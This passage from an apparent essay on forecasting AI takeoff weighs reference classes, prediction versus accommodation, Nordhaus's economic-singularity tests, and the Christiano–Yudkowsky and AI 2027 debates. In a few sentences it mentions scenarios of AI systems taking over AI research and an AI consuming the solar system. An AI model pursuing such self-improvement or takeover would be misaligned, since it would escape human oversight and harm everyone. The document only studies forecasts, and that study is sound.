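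Take the question of whether AI's abilities will make a large jump, meaning one worth at least a century of earlier progress. The forecaster lists some candidate classes and states, for each, what would have to be true of AI for that class to be informative:

| Reference class | What would make it relevant | Cases with a large jump |
|---|---|---|
| All the trends AI Impacts studied | AI improves in the same way as other technologies | 15 of 38 (39%) |
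| Desirable features of products | General ability is a by-product of what developers aim at | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| How well products serve their main purpose | Developers can measure usefulness and aim at it directly | 0 of 6 |
| Chess programs and image recognition | Future AI research resembles earlier AI research | 0 of 2 |
| The evolution of humans from apes | A small change in design can make a mind general | 1 of 1, though nobody has measured it in years of progress |

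The shares run from zero to 100 per cent, and even the classes with more than a handful of cases differ widely. None of these shares is the chance of a jump in the next ten years, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and some of those trends cover centuries.

The estimate depends on how much weight the forecaster gives each group of past cases. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster takes the shares at face value and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AI resembles products improving at their main purpose, and a 30 per cent chance that it resembles their incidental features. The estimate is then $0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.69$, or about 21 per cent. Reversing the weights raises it to about 48 per cent.

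Finding out whether the developers' tests measure usefulness would help narrow that range, because the answer determines which of the two classes AI belongs to. More examples of ships and bridges would do little to narrow it.

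## Discounting explanations that were fitted after the event

Most people who offer historical arguments about growth and AI knew how the history turned out before they explained it. Kremer knew that the Old World had pulled ahead of Tasmania, and Yudkowsky and Christiano knew that humans had far outstripped chimpanzees. Philosophers have long argued over whether such explanations deserve less trust for this reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that scientific thinkers shouldn't make much of them.

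### Why the date seems irrelevant

The likelihood ratio seems to support Mill's view, because it doesn't depend on when somebody thought of a theory. For example, Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's physics implies. When Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the extra drift, physicists counted this as strong evidence for the theory, even though astronomers had known about the drift for decades.

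Giving extra credit for predictions can also seem to reward ignorance. Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* describes a puzzle from the philosopher Alan Musgrave. One scientist builds a theory to fit two sets of data, while another reaches the same theory using only the first set. If data used to build a theory can't support it, the second set supports the theory only for the scientist who didn't use it.

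A fact used to build a theory can still support it, though some philosophers have argued that it never does. Colin Howson's counterexample to their view is an urn of black and white tickets. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets, replacing each one, and 630 are black. The hypothesis that about 63 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black comes entirely from the draws, and the draws support it very well. But this works because the person already knows that the urn contains a fixed proportion of black tickets, and nobody has comparable background knowledge about economic transitions.

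The economist John Maynard Keynes thought the special value of prediction was "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it. Keynes thought this reason makes the hypothesis stronger, and that a mere guess is no better supported because it was made before the data were seen.

Most philosophers who still favour predictions accept much of this. They defend *weak predictivism*, which holds that a successful prediction is a sign of some other good quality in a theory or its author. They disagree about which quality that is.

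### What a correct prediction shows about the theorist

In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) imagines two people and a coin that seems normal. One watches 99 tosses, reports the results and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. The other predicts all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both have now asserted the same 100 results, and the same 99 tosses support them. Yet most people give the first person's prediction about the last toss a probability of about one half and the second person's a probability close to one.

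Maher argues that the second person probably has a reliable method. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is $(1/2)^{99}$, or about one in $6 \times 10^{29}$. Even if only one person in a trillion could reliably predict coin tosses, a reliable method would explain the record far better than luck.

Theories about technology offer no such overwhelming records, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose half of all theorists have a method that is right 90 per cent of the time, half have one that is right 10 per cent of the time, and outsiders can't tell them apart. When a theorist makes a correct prediction,

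$$P(\text{good method} \mid \text{correct prediction}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

The chance that the theorist's next prediction will be right is then $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 82 per cent.

Suppose the theorist waits for the outcome and then produces a theory that fits it. Either kind of theorist could have done this, so the fit has a probability of 1 in both cases. The chance that the theorist has a good method stays at 50 per cent, and so does the chance that the next prediction will be right.

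That result holds only if everyone finds it equally easy to fit an explanation to the facts. If theorists with a good method always found a fit and the others found one only 80 per cent of the time, a fit would raise the chance of a good method to about 56 per cent. So an explanation fitted afterwards can still be some evidence of a good method when the facts are hard to fit.

Maher finds the same effect in the history of chemistry. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev published a table of 62 elements, with gaps where he expected others, and described three of the missing ones in detail. Chemists were sceptical because earlier attempts to find patterns among the elements had gone badly. After chemists found two of the three elements he had described, the Royal Society awarded him a medal without waiting for the third. The table now fitted 64 elements instead of 62, which Maher thinks is far too small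 a difference to explain why chemists changed their minds. Historians still disagree about how much it mattered that the predictions came before the discoveries.

The philosopher Marc Lange noticed that Maher's effect nearly disappears if the coin alternates between heads and tails. After 99 such tosses, most people would expect the pattern to continue, even if nobody had predicted it. Lange thinks the important question is whether something ties the facts together. Ten unrelated explanations for ten historical episodes give little basis for predicting anything about the eleventh.

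### Whether the theory needed the fact

John Worrall, another philosopher of science, examines the theory rather than the theorist, asking whether anyone needed the fact to build the theory. Philosophers call a fact *use-novel* if nobody used it to build the theory, even if people already knew it.

Many theories leave some number or detail open, and researchers use data to fill it in. For example, the theory that light is a wave doesn't specify the wavelength of a sodium lamp's yellow light. A physicist can shine the light through two slits, measure the bright and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength from them. The completed theory then fits the bands, but if the bands had been a different width, a different wavelength would have made the theory fit equally well. In Worrall's terms, the bands give only *conditional* support, because they support this version of the wave theory only for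 someone who already accepts that light is a wave.

A more extreme case is Philip Gosse's theory that God created the Earth a few thousand years ago with the fossils already in the rock. The fossils are a reason for a creationist to adopt Gosse's version, but not for anyone else to become a creationist.

A theory can earn support beyond its existing believers in two ways. First, it may predict a new fact. The astronomer John Couch Adams inferred another planet from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. He had used the irregularities to reconcile Newton's theory with observation, so they didn't support the theory, but the discovery of Neptune did. Second, the theory may imply an old fact without any adjustment. Astronomers had long known that Mars sometimes appears to move backwards. Copernicus's theory implies this because the Earth periodically overtakes Mars, whereas astronomers who put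 the Earth at the centre had to add extra circles to the planets' paths.

This also answers Musgrave's puzzle. One of the two scientists reached the theory without the second set of data. Since those data weren't needed to construct the theory, they support it no matter who proposes it.

In Kremer's island test, the Old World's population density gives his mechanism no independent support, because he used it to calibrate the model. The rough match for Australia and Tasmania does count in the mechanism's favour.

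Choi points out that in a mature science it is usually clear whether theory or data fixed a detail, but in a young field someone can nearly always find a theoretical reason for a choice that the data suggested. A researcher studying political attitudes could justify analysing only men by claiming that they are more ideological, or only women by claiming that they are more sensitive to context. Theories of AI takeoff have this problem too, since none is developed enough to settle which choices follow from it.

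### Overfitting

An overfitted theory predicts badly because it fits accidental patterns in the data that won't recur. Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that fitting known data is a fault only when the method doesn't guard against overfitting.

"Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting" compares two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Suppose both have the same 20 daily measurements of a sunflower's height, made with a ruler that is often off by a centimetre. Penny draws a curve using the first ten measurements and correctly predicts the other ten. Annie waits for all 20 and draws her curve through them. If Annie's curve bends to pass through every point, she has treated the ruler's errors as changes in the plant's height. Penny might have made the same mistake with her first ten points, but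 then her predictions would probably have failed, so their success is evidence that she avoided it.

Hitchcock and Sober measure the risk with a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting curve}) - k$$

Here $k$ is the number of adjustable quantities in the model. Suppose a straight line has two, and the logarithm of the probability it gives the data is −30. Its score is then −30 − 2 = −32. A wavy curve with eight makes the same data about 20 times as probable, which raises the logarithm to −27, but its score is −27 − 8 = −35, so the line should predict better even though it fits the data less well.

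Anyone who can calculate both scores doesn't need to know that Penny predicted and Annie didn't. That difference also doesn't matter if they propose the same curve. It matters when outsiders can't see how a theorist built a theory or how many adjustable parts it has, which is true of most theories of takeoff. Nobody can count the adjustable parts in Yudkowsky's account of human evolution or in Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption, so a record of successful predictions would be especially useful for judging these accounts.

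### Doubts about rewarding novelty

Annie used twice as much data as Penny, so if she also guarded against overfitting, her curve should usually be the better one. More generally, Syrjänen (2022) finds in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* that novel predictions have only modest advantages in limited circumstances, and that fitting more data can often outweigh those advantages.

Syrjänen also argues that competition among theorists weakens the inference from a theory's success to its truth. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right by chance. Anyone applying Maher's reasoning therefore needs to account for how many people tried. So many people make forecasts about AI that somebody will have foreseen almost any development, and finding that person afterwards is very little evidence that their theory is true.

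Syrjänen would judge a theory by its veridicality, specificity, scope and counterfactual depth rather than its novelty. Roughly, these concern whether the theory's implications are true, how precise they are, how much the theory covers, and how well it accounts for what would happen under other conditions. Precise claims about many different facts are less likely to fit those facts by accident, so this standard would also screen out most of the explanations that predictivists distrust.

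Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that fitting a theory to the data afterwards has an advantage of its own. Researchers may be tempted to drop an awkward result if they have made a public prediction, but they have little reason to tamper with the data if they will accept whatever they find. Dellsén doesn't think this cancels the advantages of prediction, since a theory can benefit from both.

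Choi replies that *preregistration*, in which researchers deposit their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, removes much of that temptation. He thinks every main version of predictivism supports the practice. For Maher's version, a full register shows a researcher's failures as well as successes. For Lange's, it shows whether researchers selected results to produce a pattern. For example, someone who planned 35 coin tosses could report only 20 of them, chosen so that heads and tails seem to alternate.

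Preregistration has a mixed record. Researchers often depart from their plans, and one study estimated that close to half of the plans in a large repository never led to a publication. A journal retracted a prominent paper claiming that preregistration and similar practices make findings easier to replicate, after critics noted, among other problems, that its authors hadn't preregistered that claim. The evidence is better for *registered reports*, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the results. These report positive findings less often than ordinary papers, as one would expect if they prevent researchers and journals from discarding negative results.

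### Graphs of AI progress drawn afterwards

The same dispute arose when Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed the history of neural networks. Ngo thought the networks had improved fairly continuously over many decades. Yudkowsky remembered a sharp break around 2006, when researchers found a way to train networks with more layers. Before then, he said, bigger networks often just didn't work. He added that he would not be very impressed by a graph drawn afterward that made progress look continuous "unless somebody at the time was using that particular graph" to predict roughly the right capabilities.

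In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky guaranteed that even after a fast takeoff, people would be able to look back and find earlier systems that seemed to foreshadow it. If so, finding such systems afterwards is only weak evidence that progress was gradual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone could find a smooth-looking graph afterwards 95 per cent of the time if progress were gradual and 90 per cent of the time if it were sudden. Finding one would then multiply the odds of gradual progress by only 1.06. If someone instead chose the graph beforehand, and it had a 60 per cent chance of staying smooth under gradual progress and a 10 per cent chance under sudden progress, a smooth result would multiply the odds by six.

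But Yudkowsky's own examples should meet the same standard. One is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo contained only a small amount of new technology and yet broke the trend in Go performance. People had ranked Go players by strength long before AlphaGo, so he didn't invent the measure after the event, but he did choose Go afterwards from among the many tasks that researchers were working on. When Ngo asked what he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about the abilities AI would gain, Yudkowsky could recall nothing notable and said his theory wasn't really supposed to supply such forecasts.

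AlphaGo is reasonable evidence that performance on a single task can jump. It is much weaker evidence for a threshold in general intelligence, because Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that such a threshold would make computers suddenly much better at Go.

In the later discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. He asked whether Yudkowsky had a mental picture of how the quality of chess programs had changed over time, and whether neural networks had caused a noticeable jump. This was a good question because someone who hadn't looked at the existing chess record could still commit to an answer and be wrong.

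Yudkowsky was more even-handed about GPT-3. He called it some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had worked on it at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction. Yudkowsky also counted it as some evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had expected.

Yudkowsky also concluded from GPT-3 that producing such text must need shallower thinking than he had supposed. This lesson is harder to test because, in Worrall's terms, the depth of a task is a detail that Yudkowsky's theory doesn't settle in advance. When an AI system succeeds, he can conclude either that the task was shallow or that the system had become deep. He thought AlphaGo had probably been thinking more deeply than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer from the 1990s. If a future system wrote good scientific papers, he would suspect that its shallow learning had added up to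 something deep. Successes interpreted this way support his theory only for people who already accept it.

Yudkowsky's standard weakens his own reading of both systems, though less for GPT-3, where he acknowledged that someone else had done better. He also made some predictions that could prove wrong. He was fairly sure that GPT-4 would not produce sound scientific papers, and he largely expected the same of GPT-5 if it was just a larger version of GPT-3. Ngo, for his part, had said that Go should have looked easy because it resembles chess. He likewise admitted that Yudkowsky could dismiss this remark because it came after the event. He then predicted that AI would be able to do mathematics without deep thought, but the two would have to agree on how to recognise deep thought before they could score that prediction.

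### Ways to limit hindsight

The simplest safeguard is a dated statement that names the measure, the deadline and the probability of each outcome under each rival theory. A public bet includes some of these, but usually not the reasoning. The statement should also record what its author already knew. *State of the field*, by Douglas and Magnus, describes a scientist who secretly gathers data and then announces the result as a prediction. Honest forecasters can create a milder form of this problem. Ngo remembered Christiano being optimistic about language models when Ngo visited OpenAI in the summer of 2018. But he didn't know how far OpenAI had already got with GPT-2, so he couldn't tell how much foresight Christiano's optimism had taken.

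Researchers can test a model without waiting for new data by fitting it to data up to some past date and checking its forecasts against what came later. This is called *backtesting*. Roodman did this when he fitted his model to output before 1700, and Hanson did it when he refitted his to data up to 1900.

World population, for example, grew from 3.0 billion in 1960 to 3.7 billion in 1970. One rule for projecting later growth is to add 0.7 billion each decade, and another is to keep the percentage growth rate constant.

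| Rule, using only 1960 and 1970 | Forecast for 1990 (billions) | Forecast for 2023 (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number each decade | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Grow by the same percentage | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| Actual population | 5.3 | 8.1 |

Someone who compared the rules in 1990 would have found that constant addition came slightly closer. But anyone who chooses it for that reason has used the 1990 figure to choose the rule, and can't also count that figure as a successful prediction. The 2023 figure is a fairer test, and the rule does reasonably well on it.

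Even this test isn't fully blind, because everyone who sets up such a comparison today knows that population growth slowed. Von Foerster's curve would look worse than these rules, but the choice of rules benefits from hindsight even when the later data are left out of the fitting.

Researchers should also report how many alternatives they tried. The philosopher Deborah Mayo discusses a study that compared many aspects of infant training, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. It found several strong correlations, but with so many comparisons some would probably have appeared by chance. If each of 20 unrelated comparisons has a 5 per cent chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one will is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. Someone who plots 20 measures of AI progress and publishes the smoothest should also show the other 19.

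People can't forget what happened, but researchers may be able to get round this by training a language model only on text written before a cut-off date and then asking it about later events. For *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), Songrun He and three other finance researchers built a series of such models and used them to predict the next day's share returns from financial news. Trading strategies based on these predictions performed about as well, relative to their risk, as one based on a much larger model without that restriction. Knowledge of later events therefore probably gave the larger model only a modest advantage at that task.

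A test of growth theories would be much harder. Researchers could train a model on text from before 1760, describe Kremer's mechanism and a rival one to it, and have it estimate the probability of a large rise in incomes over the next century under each. The model might be weak, because far less text survives from that period, and a modern editor's footnote in the training text could reveal what happened later. The researchers would also be choosing the questions and describing the theories already knowing about the industrial revolution.

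## Deriving predictions that can be checked early

Dated predictions protect theorists from hindsight bias, but theories of takeoff seldom include them. These theories describe an event that may be decades away, so testing them sooner requires working out what they imply about the years before it.

Volcanologists face a smaller version of this problem. Take the theory that a restless volcano will erupt because magma is rising beneath it. Getting from there to something that people can check this year takes four steps:

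1. State the mechanism. Magma is collecting a few kilometres below the summit.
2. Add the auxiliary assumptions, the extra premises that connect the mechanism to an observation. The magma pushes the ground upwards instead of spreading sideways, and the GPS station on the summit works.
3. Name a measurable quantity and a date. The summit will rise by at least ten centimetres by the end of June.
4. Ask what the rival theory implies about the same quantity. If hot groundwater is causing the tremors, the ground may swell too. Magma also gives off a lot of sulphur dioxide, which groundwater alone does not, so the gas is a better thing to measure.

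The last step is easy to skip, but a forecaster who skips it can make a precise prediction, see it come true, and learn almost nothing about which theory is right.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus took most of these steps for a theory of explosive growth. He asked whether rapid improvement in computing would eventually make the whole economy grow faster and faster, and he counted growth above 20 per cent a year as a singularity.

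His model has two inputs, labour and *information capital*, such as computers and software. Information capital improves quickly while labour grows slowly. What happens next depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$, which measures how easily firms can use one input in place of the other. With $K$ for the amount of capital, $A$ for its quality, $L$ for labour and $c$ for a constant, a standard version of such a model gives

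$$\frac{\text{capital's share of income}}{\text{labour's share of income}} = c\left(\frac{AK}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

Suppose capital earns a third of all income, and effective capital per worker then grows tenfold. If $\sigma$ is 1.25, capital's share rises to 44 per cent. If $\sigma$ is 0.8, it falls to 22 per cent, because labour has become the scarce input that limits output. With $\sigma$ above 1, machines whose output pays for more machines make up a growing share of the economy. Nordhaus simulated an economy with $\sigma$ at 1.25, a fixed amount of labour, and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years.

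The model can be tested early because it predicts that other quantities will change before growth explodes. Nordhaus derived six tests and applied them to the United States. The figures given here end between 2012 and 2015, when he was drafting the paper.

| What the theory implies | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution is above 1 | Close to 1, and hard to measure | Ambiguous |
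| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It had risen by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital becomes most of the capital stock | Its share had risen, although the share of computers had recently fallen | Passed |
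| Official statistics miss large gains, which show up in industries that use computers | No broad rise in those industries | Failed |

Nordhaus extended the two trends that had passed his tests to see when they would become dramatic. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share passes 80 per cent. If capital's share rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital would take more than a century to become dramatic. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

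The 2100 date deserves less weight than the tests themselves. It assumes that the old trend continues in a straight line, though the process is supposed to accelerate, and Nordhaus called such projections primitive. If his mechanism is at work, capital's share should start rising faster well before 2100, and that acceleration is the sign to look for.

The fourth step, faster productivity growth, is the theory's central implication. But he also noted that it could have other causes, so observing it would have been weak evidence for the theory.

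### What the latest data show

American productivity growth has picked up since then. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.4 per cent higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle. The recent rate is close to the average since 1947, which is 2.2 per cent, so it is fast only compared with the slow cycle before it.

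A rival explanation for the rise in productivity involves no new technology. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that firms come out of a downturn with more hours of work than they need, and output per hour rises as they cut the excess. Growth in labour input through 2025 was about 1.3 percentage points a year slower than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. Either explanation fits those figures, but growth in capital input also fell, which counts against the view that firms were replacing workers with machines.

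Capital's share of output has continued to rise. Workers received 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, leaving about 47 per cent for capital. At Nordhaus's rate, capital's share would reach 80 per cent in about 70 years, so his date of 2100 has hardly changed.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) uses twelve measures, including three of Nordhaus's tests. In July 2026 the lab classed two of them as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and found no decisive evidence. That month, economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) also found limited signs of broad transformation in output and employment, although financial markets had reacted strongly to news about AI.

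The lab compares recent values with simulations in which each measure stays around its 2010 level, and calls the evidence "strong" when a measure is above 95 per cent of them. A measure that was rising before 2010 and kept rising will tend to meet this threshold. The lab intended this, because it wants a persistent trend to count as evidence. But its two strong results, for capital's share and for the share of software and research in business assets, both continue old trends. Someone who thinks AI has had no effect on the economy would also have predicted them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

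Two of the lab's own additions seem more informative. One traces each dollar spent on electronics down the supply chain and measures the share that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. A share of 100 per cent would mean that machines were making machines with no paid labour at any stage. This is very close to the theory's mechanism, and few rival theories would predict a large rise. So far the share has been flat or slightly falling.

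The other is the real interest rate. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. The rate could rise years before output does, and the lab rates it as mild evidence. But it reflects what investors believe about the future, and they could be wrong.

The lab dropped Nordhaus's capital-output ratio because it could not tell which way the ratio should go, and a prediction isn't fully derived until its direction is known. The ratio might rise at first, if capital accumulated before automation raised output much, then fall as each machine produced ever more. In Nordhaus's own equations, output per unit of capital eventually grows without limit, so the ratio would rise only if statisticians counted better machines as more capital. His failed test was therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than it looked.

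### The doubling of world output

Christiano's criterion, that world output will double over a complete four years before it first doubles in one, has a clearer direction. An economy that doubles in $T$ years grows at an average annual rate of

$$g = 2^{1/T} - 1$$

This is about 19 per cent for four years and 100 per cent for one, against roughly 3 per cent now.

The word "complete" means that the four years must end before the one-year doubling starts. Without this requirement, almost every takeoff would count as gradual, because any four years that end with a one-year doubling also contain a doubling.

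Some arithmetic shows where this puts the dividing line. If the growth rate, continuously compounded, rises by the same factor $r$ each year, the four years before the first one-year doubling will themselves double output only if

$$\frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{r^2} + \frac{1}{r^3} + \frac{1}{r^4} \ge 1$$

which requires $r$ to be no more than about 1.93. At that limit, growth runs at about 5, 10, 21 and 43 per cent in successive years and then reaches 100. Getting there from 3 per cent takes a little under five years. Christiano's "gradual" therefore includes changes that most people would find extremely sudden. If growth instead went 3, 3, 3, 10 and then 100 per cent, output would have risen by only a fifth before the year in which it doubled, and the takeoff would count as fast.

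Yudkowsky accepted that the criterion divides his view from Christiano's. In their exchange, he said he would happily argue that no four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as the one-year doubling. But he objected to the picture of growth jumping from 3 per cent to 3,000 per cent, because he expects growth to stay on trend until everyone suddenly dies.

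So the criterion can't separate the two views in time to help him. Yudkowsky expects no run-up, but Christiano also expects ordinary years before one begins. Ordinary growth alongside very capable AI would count somewhat against Christiano, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect it too, so it wouldn't favor Yudkowsky's view over theirs.

His reasons for expecting ordinary growth are partly testable. In the later discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he described world output as the sum of so many small things, with so many bottlenecks between them, that a large improvement in one hardly changes the total. Many of the bottlenecks are legal. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is little use if approval takes years. A car that can drive itself in 99 per cent of situations is little use on existing roads. It could be very useful in a new city built around such cars, but he thinks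 nobody will get permission to build one.

Christiano answered that AI could also improve factories, robots, solar panels and mining equipment, and that it would be strange if every government in the world refused to allow it. He suggested that this might yield shorter-term predictions. One could check, for example, whether any country that lets AI run its factories starts growing much faster than its neighbours.

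Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed a bet on whether world output would grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely, though perhaps too late to be much help. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic year, and so stated this auxiliary assumption before the outcome was known. He said 10 per cent growth from AI was compatible with his model but sounded much more like Christiano's. They left the bet unfinished because Christiano could win it early, while Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended.

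### Claiming that others were caught flat-footed

Yudkowsky had nevertheless written as if the evidence already favoured him. He said that the sort of person who accepted Hanson's arguments in 2008 "gets caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Christiano replied that anyone who says this must be making some prediction, and asked what it was.

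They tried it on Codex, a model for writing computer code that OpenAI had released that summer. Yudkowsky expected jumps in its abilities and some imitators, then asked what Christiano predicted differently. Christiano guessed that its value would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He thought he might be persuaded to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's forecast.

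Saying that anything could happen is more of a prediction than it seems. Christiano pointed out that a theorist who says this should lose a little credibility each time the boring thing happens. Suppose Christiano gave steady doubling a 50 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky, who had spread his probability over many outcomes, gave it 20 per cent. Steady doubling would then multiply the odds in Christiano's favour by 2.5, and any other outcome would multiply them by 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6.

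Yudkowsky later said that both he and Christiano would forecast the near future by extending straight lines wherever they could. If so, their probabilities for Codex should have been about the same, and its progress couldn't support one view over the other. Christiano accepted that this was possible, but said that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't look back in five years and point out how closely the world had matched his view. That seems right, and it applies to Christiano as well. They did eventually find something to bet on, which was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

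A better candidate came up during the conversation. Christiano expected that before any takeoff, the AI industry would be investing trillions of dollars and probably earning trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. They seemed to disagree about something that could be measured years before the end. But a little over an hour later, Yudkowsky wrote that a trillion dollars could go into what looks like AI research while the system that ends the world comes from a strange prototype outside that work.

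The two remarks are consistent if the first was mainly about revenue and the second only about spending. Heavy investment would then be weak evidence about who is right, and very large revenues would be stronger evidence. Still, just one extra premise, about where in the industry the decisive system comes from, removed most of the test.

### Failed predictions and the premises behind them

The physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906 why this is always possible. An experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis alone, because getting a prediction out of it requires other premises about the instruments and the surroundings. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all of our beliefs in 1951. If a theory $T$ and auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ together imply an observation $O$, then

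$$\text{not } O \;\Rightarrow\; \text{not } T \;\text{ or not } A_1 \;\text{ or } \dots \text{ or not } A_n$$

Something in the set is false, but logic alone can't identify what.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes the right response. With Uranus, astronomers gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets and found Neptune. To explain Mercury's drift, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it, and Newton's theory turned out to be at fault.

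Both rescues came with a second prediction, that people who looked for the violated premise would find it. John Wentworth proposed the same remedy in the forum discussion of expected utility theory. He had predicted that bacteria suppress chemical reactions whose inputs are worth more to the cell than their outputs. He wouldn't drop the theory at once if a biologist found a cell running such a reaction, because cells sometimes burn energy to respond quickly or to hold a chemical at a steady level, which his simple model leaves out. He would predict that the biologist could find some unnoticed purpose of this kind, and he said that finding none would be a very serious blow to the theory.

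Another participant compared this to a heat engine. Thermodynamics limits the fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work to $1 - T_{\text{cold}}/T_{\text{hot}}$, with temperatures in kelvin. For an engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 40 per cent. An engineer who measured 45 per cent would suspect a hidden source of energy, such as a battery in the casing, before doubting thermodynamics, but could open the casing to check.

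One objector in the discussion complained that this sounded like saying the theory survives even if its prediction is false. A hypothetical example can illustrate when the complaint is fair. Suppose the prediction fails 20 per cent of the time if the theory is true, because an auxiliary assumption is wrong, and 50 per cent of the time if the theory is false. After a failure, investigators find the faulty assumption 90 per cent of the time if the theory is true, and find something that looks like one 20 per cent of the time if it is false.

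| Outcome | If the theory is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction succeeds | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| It fails, and investigators find a faulty assumption | 18% | 10% | 1.8 |
| It fails, and they find nothing | 2% | 40% | 0.05 |

A failure that leads to the discovery of a genuinely faulty assumption can thus support the theory slightly more than a plain success, while a failure with no such discovery is close to fatal. But if the theorist is so lenient about what counts as a faulty assumption that investigators would find one 90 per cent of the time even if the theory were false, the ratio for a failure with a faulty assumption drops from 1.8 to 0.18/0.45, or 0.4. This is the same as the ratio for the failure alone, so finding a faulty assumption adds no support for the theory.

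Nordhaus's sixth test is a good example from economics. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that productivity was rising fast and that official statistics were missing it. That would excuse the failure of the productivity test by rejecting an auxiliary assumption, that the statistics were accurate. Nordhaus reasoned that if firms were buying computers and software that were far better than the statistics recorded, the industries using them should have shown unexplained gains in their own productivity. He looked for such gains across the economy and didn't find them.

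Yudkowsky's appeal to regulation could meet the same standard. If regulation keeps impressive AI from affecting output, AI should have much larger effects in industries with few rules. He came close to predicting this when he said that, if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose something lightly regulated, such as Codex or romantic chatbots. Christiano named one of his auxiliary assumptions in advance. He said a fast takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. After a fast takeoff, he could fairly cite this exception only if capable systems had been left unused.

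### Two forecasts that agree about the next few years

The most detailed rival to the normal technology view is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others. In it, AI systems take over AI research and rapidly make themselves far more capable than people. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the same team at AI Futures Project, puts the start of such a self-improvement loop 2 to 10 years away and calls this the two sides' biggest disagreement.

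At a workshop in July 2025, members of both groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none, even though their forecasts are very different. They then wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

Both groups think AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of *strong AGI*, which they define as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They think it will probably not arrive before 2029. They also think AI could match or beat experts on nearly all the standard benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

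High benchmark scores with patchy everyday performance are therefore no evidence for either side. Neither is a modest acceleration of AI research, since both sides expect that when AI takes over one part of the work, some other part will slow down the rest. People can check the early months of *AI 2027* against events, but a good match would be little evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor wherever both sides expected the same things.

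They disagree about what comes later:

| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | More likely than not within a decade | Not soon, and not from work in the laboratory alone |
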